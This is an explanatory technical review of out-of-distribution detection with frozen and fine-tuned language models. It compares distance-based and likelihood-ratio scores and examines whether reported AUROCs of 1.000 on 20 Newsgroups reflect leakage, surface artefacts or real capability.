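# Near-perfect out-of-distribution detection by pre-trained language models: leakage or real capability?

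## What does it mean for a language model to detect an out-of-distribution input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to the kind of data that a machine-learning system is meant to handle. A classifier that sorts posts into twenty topics has to assign one of them to every input, so it might label a request for a restaurant table as hockey or cryptography, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores each input. When the score is too low, the system can decline to answer or pass the input to a person.

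Much of the early work concerned images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established the usual test, which is to train a model on one dataset, mix held-out inputs from that dataset with inputs from elsewhere, and measure how well a score tells the two apart. For text, researchers came to usually start with a pre-trained language model, a network already trained on a very large body of general text. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the dataset of interest and built the detector from the result. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, skipped the fine-tuning and reported an AUROC of 1.000, the highest value possible, on several pairs of datasets. Interpreting that number requires some definitions that are easy to misread.

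### In-distribution relative to what?

Hendrycks and Gimpel used "in-distribution" (ID) to mean the distribution of the model's own training data. That definition no longer works when the training data is a large part of the written internet, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, say the term needs to be reconsidered. Uppaal and colleagues, in a footnote, define ID data as the downstream dataset of interest, whatever the pre-training data contained.

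So an OOD input can be familiar to the model. Film reviews may be common in the pre-training data and still count as OOD when the ID dataset is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Uppaal and colleagues use IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, as OOD data when 20 Newsgroups is ID, and as ID data when the OOD inputs come from SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews.

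Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, do not allow that last pairing. They do not treat IMDB and SST-2 as OOD to each other, because both use the labels positive and negative and a classifier for one can sensibly accept texts from the other. Both positions are defensible, since no property of the text determines what counts as OOD and the experimenter has to decide.

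"Zero-shot" also needs care, because elsewhere in machine learning it suggests that a system gets no examples of the task. Uppaal and colleagues mean only that no ID or OOD example updates the model's weights. Their detector still needs ID examples (the fit set) to compute its statistics, and the 20 Newsgroups training split that supplies them holds 11,314 posts. One of their two scores also uses every post's topic label. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and call the setting "zero-grad". That name is better because the method uses plenty of data but takes no gradient steps.

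### The procedure

A distance-based detector takes four steps.

1. Embed each text. The frozen model turns a text $x$ into a vector $h(x)$. Uppaal and colleagues use RoBERTa, a text encoder of the BERT family, and keep the vector for the marker token that opens every text. They take it from before the classification head, since the head of a model that nobody has fine-tuned holds random weights. Averaging the vectors of all tokens gave them almost identical results. Liu and colleagues keep the vector of the last token, because LLaMA processes text from left to right and only the last position has the whole text behind it.
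2. Fit the score. From the vectors of the fit set, the detector computes class means and a covariance matrix, or simply stores the vectors for later comparison.
3. Score the test inputs, both ID texts that are not in the fit set and OOD texts. Each gets a detection score $S(x)$, by convention higher when the text looks more in-distribution.
4. Set a threshold $\lambda$. The detector accepts an input as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The usual choice of $\lambda$ lets 95% of ID inputs through. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, point out that this choice requires no OOD data, which is as it should be, since nobody running a real system has a sample of the surprises to come.

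### Five scores

The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, who designed it for image classifiers. It models each ID class as a Gaussian cloud of vectors, with a separate mean for every class and one covariance matrix for all of them:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

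Here $N_c$ is the number of fit-set texts with label $c$, and $N$ is the size of the whole fit set. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much the ID data varies along it:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The rescaling largely determines the score. Suppose each vector has just two uncorrelated numbers, and the ID data has a variance of 4 in one and 0.01 in the other. After rescaling, a text one unit from the mean along the wide direction has a squared distance of $1/4 = 0.25$. A text one unit away along the narrow direction has a squared distance of $1/0.01 = 100$. Any feature the ID texts share, such as subject or layout, can produce a narrow direction like this, and a text that lacks the feature will score very low.

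Uppaal and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, next to a rule that accepts inputs with high scores. Taken literally, their detector would accept the texts farthest from the ID data. Zhou and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They say that higher scores mean OOD, but print the formula with the minus sign. The good results in both papers suggest that the code had the direction right, but anyone who rebuilds either detector as printed will get the direction wrong.

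Sun and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption, which their own tests on image embeddings rejected, and they propose a k-nearest-neighbour score that does without it. The detector first scales every vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert_2$. It then sorts the fit set by distance from the test input and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest vector, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

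Uppaal and colleagues found $k=1$ best throughout, so in their case the score is minus the distance to the single closest ID text.

Cosine distance measures the angle between vectors and ignores their length. In the version of Zhou and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues adopt, the score (with the sign turned to the present convention) is the highest cosine similarity to any text $x_i$ in the fit set:

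$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i \frac{h(x)^\top h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert_2}$$

For vectors of length one, squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$. The cosine score and the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ therefore rank all inputs in the same order if they use the same model and fit set. Their AUROC and FPR95 must then be identical, so agreement between them is not independent evidence for a result.

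The remaining two scores need no embedding. A model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time assigns every text a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens given what came before. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a product of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so longer texts tend to score lower whatever they are about. For this reason, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, $T$, before taking the exponential, which gives $0.01^{1/3} \approx 0.22$ per token in this example. Another problem is that the likelihood under a frozen pre-trained model uses no fit set, so it doesn't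 depend on which dataset the experimenter has chosen as ID.

The likelihood ratio repairs this by comparing two models, one with parameters $\theta'$ after fine-tuning on the ID data and one with the original parameters $\theta$:

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\theta'}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

If fine-tuning raises the probability of the three-token text from 0.01 to 0.04, its score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The score is zero if the probability doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues invert the ratio, so high values mean OOD.

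The motive for subtracting a second model's log-likelihood goes back to *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). They tried to detect DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, but plain log-likelihood mostly tracked the share of G and C bases in a sequence, and its AUROC was only 0.626. They therefore subtracted the log-likelihood of a background model, trained on copies of the ID sequences with random letters swapped, to cancel whatever both models predict equally well. Zhang and colleagues used the pre-trained language model as the background. If the two true distributions were known, the ratio between them would be the best possible score (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), but a pair of language models only estimates them. The ratio also needs a fine-tuned model, so it is not a zero-shot score.

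### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector gives five ID texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five OOD texts the scores 0.75, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The full name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area equals the share of ID-OOD pairs that the score orders correctly. With five ID and five OOD texts, for example, it is the share of 25 pairs.

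| ID score | OOD scores below it | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

The points add up to 21.5, and $21.5/25 = 0.86$. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the same definition. With only five ID texts, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. The detector then accepts two of the five OOD texts, those scoring 0.75 and 0.4, and FPR95 is $2/5 = 0.40$.

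Some papers instead report "FAR95", which has two meanings. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use it to mean FPR95. Arora and colleagues use it to mean the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy example, the detector has to flag every text with a score up to 0.75 to catch all five OOD texts, so it also flags three of the five ID texts. Arora and colleagues' FAR95 is therefore 0.60, while FPR95 is 0.40 on the same scores.

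An AUROC of exactly 1 requires every ID input to score higher than every OOD input. An FPR95 of 0 is a weaker condition, because 5% of the ID inputs could still score below every OOD input, so AUROC could be as low as 0.95.

An AUROC of 1.000 can also be the result of rounding. The test splits of 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 have 5,532 and 1,821 texts, which form about ten million pairs. About 5,000 of those pairs could be in the wrong order and the AUROC would still round to 1.000. An FPR95 of 0.000 on the 1,821 OOD sentences is stricter, because accepting just one of them would raise the rounded rate to 0.001.

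An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. A score with no information about the groups gives an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Reversing the sign of the scores turns every win into a loss, which changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$. For example, multiplying the ten toy scores by −1 changes their AUROC from 0.86 to 0.14.

This happens with real data. Zhang and colleagues took 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD and scored the texts by their plain likelihood under the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The AUROC was 0.008 and the FPR95 was 0.999. With the sign of the score reversed, the AUROC would be 0.992. Most newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from reviews, and log-likelihood tends to fall with length, which probably explains the result. Reversing the sign after seeing the result would be unfair, though, because the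 experimenter would be using the OOD labels to choose it.

### Far and near, semantic and background

How impressive these numbers are depends on how the OOD texts differ from the ID texts. In a far-OOD test, the OOD texts come from a different dataset or domain. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a review sentence from SST-2, "Nelson's intentions are good", and a trivia question, "Who was the first American in space?" In a near-OOD test, the ID and OOD texts come from the same source but belong to different classes. In their example of requests to a banking assistant, "I would like to make a transfer" is ID and "What is in my bank accounts?" is OOD, because the ID classes include transfers but not balances.

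A second distinction is between semantic shift and background shift. Ren and colleagues split an input into a background part, which follows general population statistics, and a semantic part, which contains patterns specific to the ID data. Arora and colleagues apply this split to text classification by asking whether a feature depends on the label. In a semantic shift, the content tied to the label changes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the style, format or source changes but the labels still apply. For example, reviewers use much the same words to praise films on IMDB and books on GoodReads, but write "movie" in one and "book" in the other.

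| | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels | In-distribution | Background shift, far-OOD: film reviews and book reviews |
| New labels | Semantic shift, near-OOD: transfers and balances | Both shifts at once, far-OOD: review sentences and trivia questions |

The bottom right cell causes most of the confusion. Uppaal and colleagues list 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 under "semantic shift" because the labels differ, but the texts also come from different sources and differ in length, layout and register. A perfect score on that pair therefore cannot show that the detector responded to meaning. Arora and colleagues exclude such pairs from their study because, they argue, users usually know what a system is for and seldom send it inputs meant for another task.

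Because so much changes at once, a score of 1.000 on a far-OOD pair has four possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The pre-training data may have contained the test texts or near copies of them (pre-training overlap), so that the model's vectors reflect texts it has memorised. A surface artefact such as length or formatting may identify the source without any understanding of the text. The evaluation may leak, either because information about which test inputs are OOD reaches the detector or its settings (label leakage) or because the fit set contains examples of the supposedly unknown class (fit-set contamination). Finally, the score may measure a real ability to tell kinds of text apart that the model gained from pre-training.

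## Where have near-perfect scores been reported, and where do they fail?

Nearly all the perfect scores come from tests that use 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution (ID) dataset and an unrelated dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD). The same models do much worse when the ID and OOD texts come from the same source.

Before 2023, researchers mostly tested models already fine-tuned on the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that a pre-trained transformer's confidence was a strong baseline for detecting out-of-distribution text. Podolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested requests to virtual assistants and got their best results with the Mahalanobis score. Xu and colleagues (2021) studied detection without class labels in *Unsupervised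 Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. Uppaal and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning to find out what fine-tuning contributed.

### The original result

They cut each text at 256 tokens, took first-token vectors from the frozen RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters) and fitted both scores on the 20 Newsgroups training split. The OOD texts came from seven other datasets: SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews), MNLI and RTE (sentence pairs for testing logical inference), Multi30K (image captions), NewsCategory (HuffPost news items) and CLINC150 (requests to a virtual assistant). They used only the 1,000 CLINC150 requests that the dataset labels "out of scope".

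The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores both gave an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0.000 on six of the seven OOD sets. On the seventh, IMDB, the AUROC was 0.988 for nearest neighbour and 0.990 for Mahalanobis. At the usual threshold, nearest neighbour accepted 1.9% of the IMDB reviews as in-distribution, and Mahalanobis accepted 1.2%.

Uppaal and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 20 Newsgroups in three ways, each for ten passes through the training data. The first used cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The second continued the model's masked-word pre-training on the newsgroup posts before fine-tuning. The third added a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of posts on the same topic together and pushes those of other posts away. They also ran the contrastive method of Zhou and colleagues. On the seven pairs, these fine-tuned models reached AUROCs between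 0.898 and 0.988, below the frozen model's score in every case.

The difference matters more for some dataset pairs than for others. With RTE as OOD, the best of the three fine-tuned models accepted 24.8% of the OOD texts, while the frozen model accepted none. With Multi30K or CLINC150 as OOD, Zhou and colleagues' method accepted only 0.5%, which left little room for improvement.

Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. The AUROC on RTE of the model with extra pre-training fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten, while its accuracy at sorting posts into topics rose from 80.7% to 86.1%. A frozen model avoids the decline in detection but cannot sort posts on its own. Training only a classification head on top of the frozen weights gave about 61% accuracy, even after 100 passes. Getting both good detection and good classification therefore requires either stopping fine-tuning early,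 as a compromise, or running a frozen copy of the model alongside the classifier.

The six perfect scores are not six independent confirmations, because all six use the same fit set and the same ID test posts. If some peculiarity of 20 Newsgroups sets its posts apart from most other English text, that alone could produce all six scores. Uppaal and colleagues reran two of the pairs three times and found no significant change, but a frozen model with a fixed fit set and fixed test texts gives the same result each time, so the reruns are informative only about the fine-tuned models.

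One cross-dataset pair used IMDB instead of 20 Newsgroups as the ID dataset, with SST-2 as the OOD dataset. The frozen model scored 0.967 with nearest neighbour and 0.996 with Mahalanobis, while no version fine-tuned for ten passes got above 0.893. After a single pass, the best fine-tuned version reached 0.966 with Mahalanobis, still below the frozen model. The choice of score mattered more than it had on 20 Newsgroups. Nearest neighbour accepted 21.0% of the SST-2 sentences as in-distribution, while Mahalanobis accepted 0.4%.

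Even with an AUROC of 0.967, a detector can raise many false alarms if OOD texts are rare. Uppaal and colleagues list 50,000 test reviews for IMDB and 1,821 test sentences for SST-2. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the reviews, the nearest-neighbour detector would wrongly flag about 2,500 reviews and correctly flag 79% of the SST-2 sentences, or about 1,440, so most of the flagged texts would be ordinary IMDB reviews. They also report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes this imbalance into account, was only 0.582 for the OOD class.

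### The same model within one dataset

The test that the frozen model failed was built from NewsCategory, one of the six OOD sets with a perfect score. Uppaal and colleagues split the dataset's classes into ID and OOD groups, keeping near-synonyms such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together. The OOD classes included food, travel, sports and weddings. Every text came from HuffPost, so the detector had to tell subjects apart within one publication.

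The frozen model's AUROC fell to 0.816 with nearest neighbour and to 0.550 with Mahalanobis, which is little better than chance. At the usual threshold, nearest neighbour accepted 84.5% of the OOD items and Mahalanobis accepted 93.9%, compared with 95% for a random score.

Fine-tuning, which had harmed detection across datasets, now improved it. One pass of ordinary classification training raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.816 to 0.927 and the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.550 to 0.829. After ten passes the values were 0.924 and 0.887. (These come from the pass-by-pass results. In their main table, Uppaal and colleagues print the same row of numbers for cross-entropy and contrastive training, which looks like a copying error.)

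The two NewsCategory tests used the same frozen model, the same embedding method and the same two scores. Changing the ID data from newsgroup posts to other HuffPost items lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to between 0.550 and 0.816.

Ambiguous labels may account for some of the shortfall. A news item on school lunches, for example, can reasonably belong to two classes, and an editor has to pick one. Even the fine-tuned models stayed below 0.94, so a perfect score may not be possible on this split. However, label ambiguity doesn't explain why the frozen model did much worse than the fine-tuned versions on the same labels. Uppaal and colleagues limit their claim to shifts that involve a change of domain, and their title uses "Out-of-Domain" rather than "out-of-distribution".

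### Larger models without fine-tuning

RoBERTa-base is small by later standards, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with frozen LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They used the validation splits of the ID datasets as fit sets. For the far-OOD tests, they used 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 in turn as ID data, with the other datasets in their collection as OOD. They reported one figure for each ID dataset, which could hide a weak result on a single OOD set.

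The Mahalanobis and cosine scores gave AUROCs of 0.993 to 1 with 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, and 0.990 to 0.994 with SST-2. Model size made almost no difference, since the smallest model was already close to the maximum.

For near-OOD, Liu and colleagues took the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 and treated half of the classes in each domain as ID and the rest as OOD. The 7-billion-parameter model scored between 0.887 and 0.896 across domains and scoring methods. At the usual threshold, it accepted more than half of the OOD requests in every case. The 65-billion-parameter model scored between 0.951 and 0.976. Its best result was on travel requests with the cosine score, where it accepted 7.6% of the OOD requests, but on banking requests it accepted 20%.

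They conclude that near-OOD detection improves with scale. The largest model had the highest near-OOD AUROC with every distance score, and with the cosine score, AUROC rises with each increase in model size in both domains. But with the Mahalanobis score, AUROC is lower for the 30-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter model in both domains, and most of the improvement on banking requests comes with the largest model. Four models and two domains from one dataset are weak evidence for a trend.

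After fine-tuning on all the ID examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.958 to 0.980 on the two near-OOD tests, about the same as the frozen model with nine times as many parameters. Fine-tuning hardly changed the smaller model's far-OOD results.

Liu and colleagues also tried two scores based on the model's answers instead of its embeddings. The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the model assigns to any class label, and the energy score combines the raw outputs for all the labels. Because LLaMA writes its answer as text, they used the first token of each class name. On 20 Newsgroups, the four frozen models scored between 0.441 and 0.622 with maximum softmax probability and between 0.491 and 0.571 with the energy score, roughly what guessing would give.

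The 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.997 or 0.441 on the same dataset, depending on which of its numbers the detector uses. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the frozen model often failing to produce the class names. Their prompt includes the input and a place for the output but doesn't list the labels, so there is little reason to expect a frozen model to output one. The near-perfect results therefore depend on embeddings and a fit set, and don't show that the model will express low confidence or decline to answer when given an out-of-distribution input.

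With very little training, a model can distinguish newsgroup posts from other datasets almost perfectly, even while it gets the topic of most posts wrong. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on one post from each of the 20 newsgroups. It assigned only 46.3% of test posts to the right group, yet the cosine score separated newsgroup posts from the OOD datasets with an AUROC of 0.991. Training on the full set raised the accuracy to 94.4% but the AUROC only to 0.993.

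Lower numerical precision can also reduce scores. When Liu and colleagues stored the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, its Mahalanobis AUROC with SST-2 as ID fell from 0.991 to 0.955. Using 16-bit weights barely lowered it.

### The likelihood ratio of a fine-tuned model

Zhang and colleagues also reached 1.000 with the likelihood ratio, which is not zero-shot. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on the ID texts without class labels, usually for 10 to 20 passes through the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

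With 20 Newsgroups as ID, the ratio from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models had an AUROC of 1.000 against SST-2, MNLI, RTE, Multi30K, NewsCategory and IMDB. This includes the one OOD set on which the frozen RoBERTa had fallen short. Mistral scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on the same pairs. (The plain likelihood, without the comparison, put most of these pairs in the wrong order.)

For near-OOD, Zhang and colleagues used CLINC150 again, but with all 150 of its request classes as ID and its out-of-scope requests as OOD. The AUROC was 0.917 for the smaller Llama 2 model, 0.915 for the larger one and 0.913 for Mistral. At the usual threshold, each model accepted 38% to 40% of the out-of-scope requests as ID. They also reran the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses the class labels, on the same split, and it scored 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 150 labelled classes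 give this method detailed information about what counts as ID, which a likelihood ratio without labels lacks.

Two other near-OOD datasets were much easier. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven classes, Zhang and colleagues treated requests about the weather and restaurant bookings as OOD, and the ratio scored 0.987 to 0.995. On ROSTD, a dataset built for OOD detection, it scored 0.992 to 0.994. So texts from one source are not always hard to separate. A weather request probably shares few words with a request to rate a book, whereas an out-of-scope request in CLINC150 may resemble one of its 150 classes.

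The plain likelihood under the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 supports this reading. Without using any ID data, it scored 0.960 on ROSTD and 0.912 on SNIPS, compared with 0.821 on CLINC150. Much of the difference between ROSTD's ID and OOD requests must therefore be detectable without information about which requests are supposed to be normal.

Spam filtering is closer to real use, because wanted and unwanted messages arrive through the same channel. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only on legitimate messages and treated spam as OOD. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio scored 0.991 on the Enron e-mail collection but 0.866 on text messages, where it accepted almost half of the spam. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse on text messages, at 0.810. They attribute the lower text-message scores to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which make it unlike the natural language the pre-trained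 model is meant to represent.

The table sets the cross-dataset results beside those from a single dataset.

| Model and score | Fine-tuned on ID data? | AUROC, different datasets | AUROC, one dataset with different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, nearest neighbour (Uppaal and colleagues) | No | 0.988–1.000 (20 Newsgroups as ID); 0.967 (IMDB as ID) | 0.816 (NewsCategory) |
| RoBERTa-base, Mahalanobis (Uppaal and colleagues) | No | 0.990–1.000 (20 Newsgroups as ID); 0.996 (IMDB as ID) | 0.550 (NewsCategory) |
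| LLaMA 7B, cosine (Liu and colleagues) | No | 0.998 (20 Newsgroups as ID); 0.990 (SST-2 as ID) | 0.891 (CLINC150 banking); 0.887 (CLINC150 travel) |
| LLaMA 65B, cosine (Liu and colleagues) | No | 0.999 (20 Newsgroups as ID); 0.990 (SST-2 as ID) | 0.956 (CLINC150 banking); 0.976 (CLINC150 travel) |
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood ratio (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | 1.000 (20 Newsgroups as ID) | 0.917 (CLINC150); 0.993 (SNIPS); 0.994 (ROSTD) |

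Only the rows for RoBERTa-base and NewsCategory allow a strict comparison, because they use the same model, the same pair of scores and a dataset that appears on both sides. In the other rows, text length, subject and number of classes change along with the source.

### When different datasets are not enough

It would be easy to read the table as a rule that texts from different datasets are always separable. Some results contradict it.

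Liu and colleagues reran the frozen-RoBERTa method with a larger model, RoBERTa-large. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, they got 0.998 with both the Mahalanobis and the cosine score, which largely confirms the original finding. With SST-2 as ID, the results fell to 0.971 with Mahalanobis and 0.919 with cosine, and the cosine detector accepted 41.4% of the OOD texts. The cosine score is equivalent to nearest neighbour with $k=1$, so comparing it with the original nearest-neighbour results is fair. Frozen RoBERTa's near-perfect performance evidently depends partly on the use of 20 Newsgroups as ID.

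The likelihood ratio can fail outright. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve math problems, using the MATH test set as the in-distribution data. When they applied the ratio to the question alone, the AUROC was 0.968 against PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Against BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that a person could easily tell from math problems, the AUROC was 0.130, so the ratio put about 87% of the pairs of MATH and BoolQ questions in the wrong order.

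They argue that such questions are too short to be informative, so they had MetaMath generate an answer and calculated the ratio for the answer given the question. This raised the AUROC on BoolQ to 0.751, still far below the 1.000 that the same kind of ratio achieved on 20 Newsgroups.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles from the XSUM dataset, against OOD datasets that differed from XSUM to varying degrees. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each input. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.998 against Samsum, a collection of chat conversations, and 0.986 against Reddit posts. It was lower against other news, at 0.864 for the Newsroom dataset and 0.690 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The nearest-neighbour AUROC for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 0.543. PEGASUS had already been trained on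 the ID data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of a frozen model. They do show that detection can be poor when the OOD data comes from a different dataset but the same genre.

A low score can also result from the detector rather than the model. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average of the token vectors with a method that learns, from ID texts alone, which tokens to weight most. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, this raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975. The token vectors already contained the difference between the publishers, but averaging had removed most of it. The Mahalanobis score of 0.550 on NewsCategory may likewise understate what RoBERTa's vectors contain, especially since nearest neighbour got 0.816 from the same vectors.

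### Newer models

The models tested in the table date from 2023 or earlier. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the zero-shot 20 Newsgroups test with a current language model or embedding model (which turns texts into vectors).

The nearest work is on anomaly detection, a related task in which the detector learns what is normal from a collection of texts and looks for exceptions. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined various detectors with embeddings from Llama 3, Mistral, OpenAI's embedding models and several older models. They found that results depended largely on the quality of the embeddings, and that simple methods such as nearest neighbour did as well as deep-learning detectors. *TAD-Bench* (2025), which covers spam, fake news and offensive language, also reports that nearest-neighbour methods were among the more robust across embeddings.

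Neither is a replication. The typical anomaly in these benchmarks is a spam message among ordinary messages or an abusive review among ordinary reviews, which is closer to near-OOD than to a test between unrelated datasets. The results support using a simple distance score, but they don't show whether newer embeddings would close the gap on a split like NewsCategory. Testing that would be more useful than testing on 20 Newsgroups, where an AUROC of 1.000 leaves no room for improvement.

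## Why might a pre-trained model separate datasets without any leak?

A model could separate newsgroup posts from film reviews without having memorised either, because information about the kind of text helps it predict words. RoBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. In "The ___ was superb", the missing word is more likely to be "acting" in a film review and "service" in a restaurant review. The surrounding words usually indicate the text's subject, source and register (its formality and typical phrasing). Training pushes the model to use these cues because they improve its predictions. If its vectors carry this information, texts from one domain should lie close together even without domain labels.

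### Domain clusters

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for such clusters. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, EU legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. For each sentence, they averaged the token vectors from the last layer of a frozen model. They then used a Gaussian mixture to sort these averages into a chosen number of clusters, without using any information about the sources. They scored the result by purity, the share of sentences that came from the most common source in their cluster.

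They also tried first using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the vectors to their directions of greatest variance. The table gives purity for some of the models.

| Model | 5 clusters, no PCA | 5 clusters, PCA | 15 clusters, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.7% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.2% | 79.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-2 | 37.8% | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| word2vec | 45.9% | 53.7% | 73.4% |

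The reported purity of 15.1% for random assignment to five clusters can't be right. The most common of five sources makes up at least a fifth of any cluster, so purity can't fall below 20%. The results for BERT and RoBERTa are strong even compared with 20%.

RoBERTa-base, the model that Uppaal and colleagues used, reaches only 79% to 87% here, well short of the near-perfect detection scores. But clustering is harder in one respect, because the mixture has to find the groups, whereas a detector starts with thousands of examples that all come from the ID dataset.

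Word2vec gives every word one fixed vector whatever the context, so an average of word2vec vectors reflects only which words a sentence contains. Grouping sentences by these averages into fifteen clusters still gave 73.4% purity, so much of what distinguishes these domains is vocabulary. Aharoni and Goldberg found something similar when they used 2,000 sentences from a domain to select 500,000 more from a mixed collection. An older method based on counts of short word sequences recovered 94% of the sentences that a selection with access to the true domain labels would have chosen. Ranking by cosine similarity to the average vector of a small BERT-type model recovered 89%.

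The clustering errors suggest that the vectors reflect subject matter. A subtitle that mentioned the International Criminal Court ended up in the legislation cluster, and a line of legislation about viruses ended up with the medical documents. But the vectors evidently carry other kinds of information too. Of the 597 sentences that BERT-base wrongly placed in the software cluster, 340 contained numbers. Of the 372 that it wrongly placed with the subtitles, 228 contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, a much higher share than in the collection as a whole.

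The distance between clusters is also related to how well a translation system trained on one domain works on another. Aharoni and Goldberg trained a system on each of five domains, tested each system on all five, and found a correlation of 0.81 between translation quality and the cosine similarity of the domains' average BERT vectors. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts quality across different domains, because the comparison appears to include each domain paired with itself, where similarity is 1 by definition and translation usually works best.

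These results are good evidence that the clusters exist, but weaker evidence about why. Aharoni and Goldberg hypothesize that word prediction produces them, reasoning that texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts. Their baselines didn't include the same network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the clustering comes from pre-training and how much from the words themselves.

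### The embedding space before and after fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues measured how a frozen RoBERTa arranges the ID data and how fine-tuning changes the arrangement. Dispersion is the average angle between the mean vectors of two classes. Compactness is the average angle between a text's vector and the mean vector of its class. The fine-tuned columns show results after ordinary classification training.

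| ID dataset | Dispersion, frozen | Dispersion, fine-tuned | Compactness, frozen | Compactness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 91.0° | 4.3° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 87.0° | 6.1° | 21.8° |
| NewsCategory | 3.1° | 88.7° | 9.2° | 33.9° |

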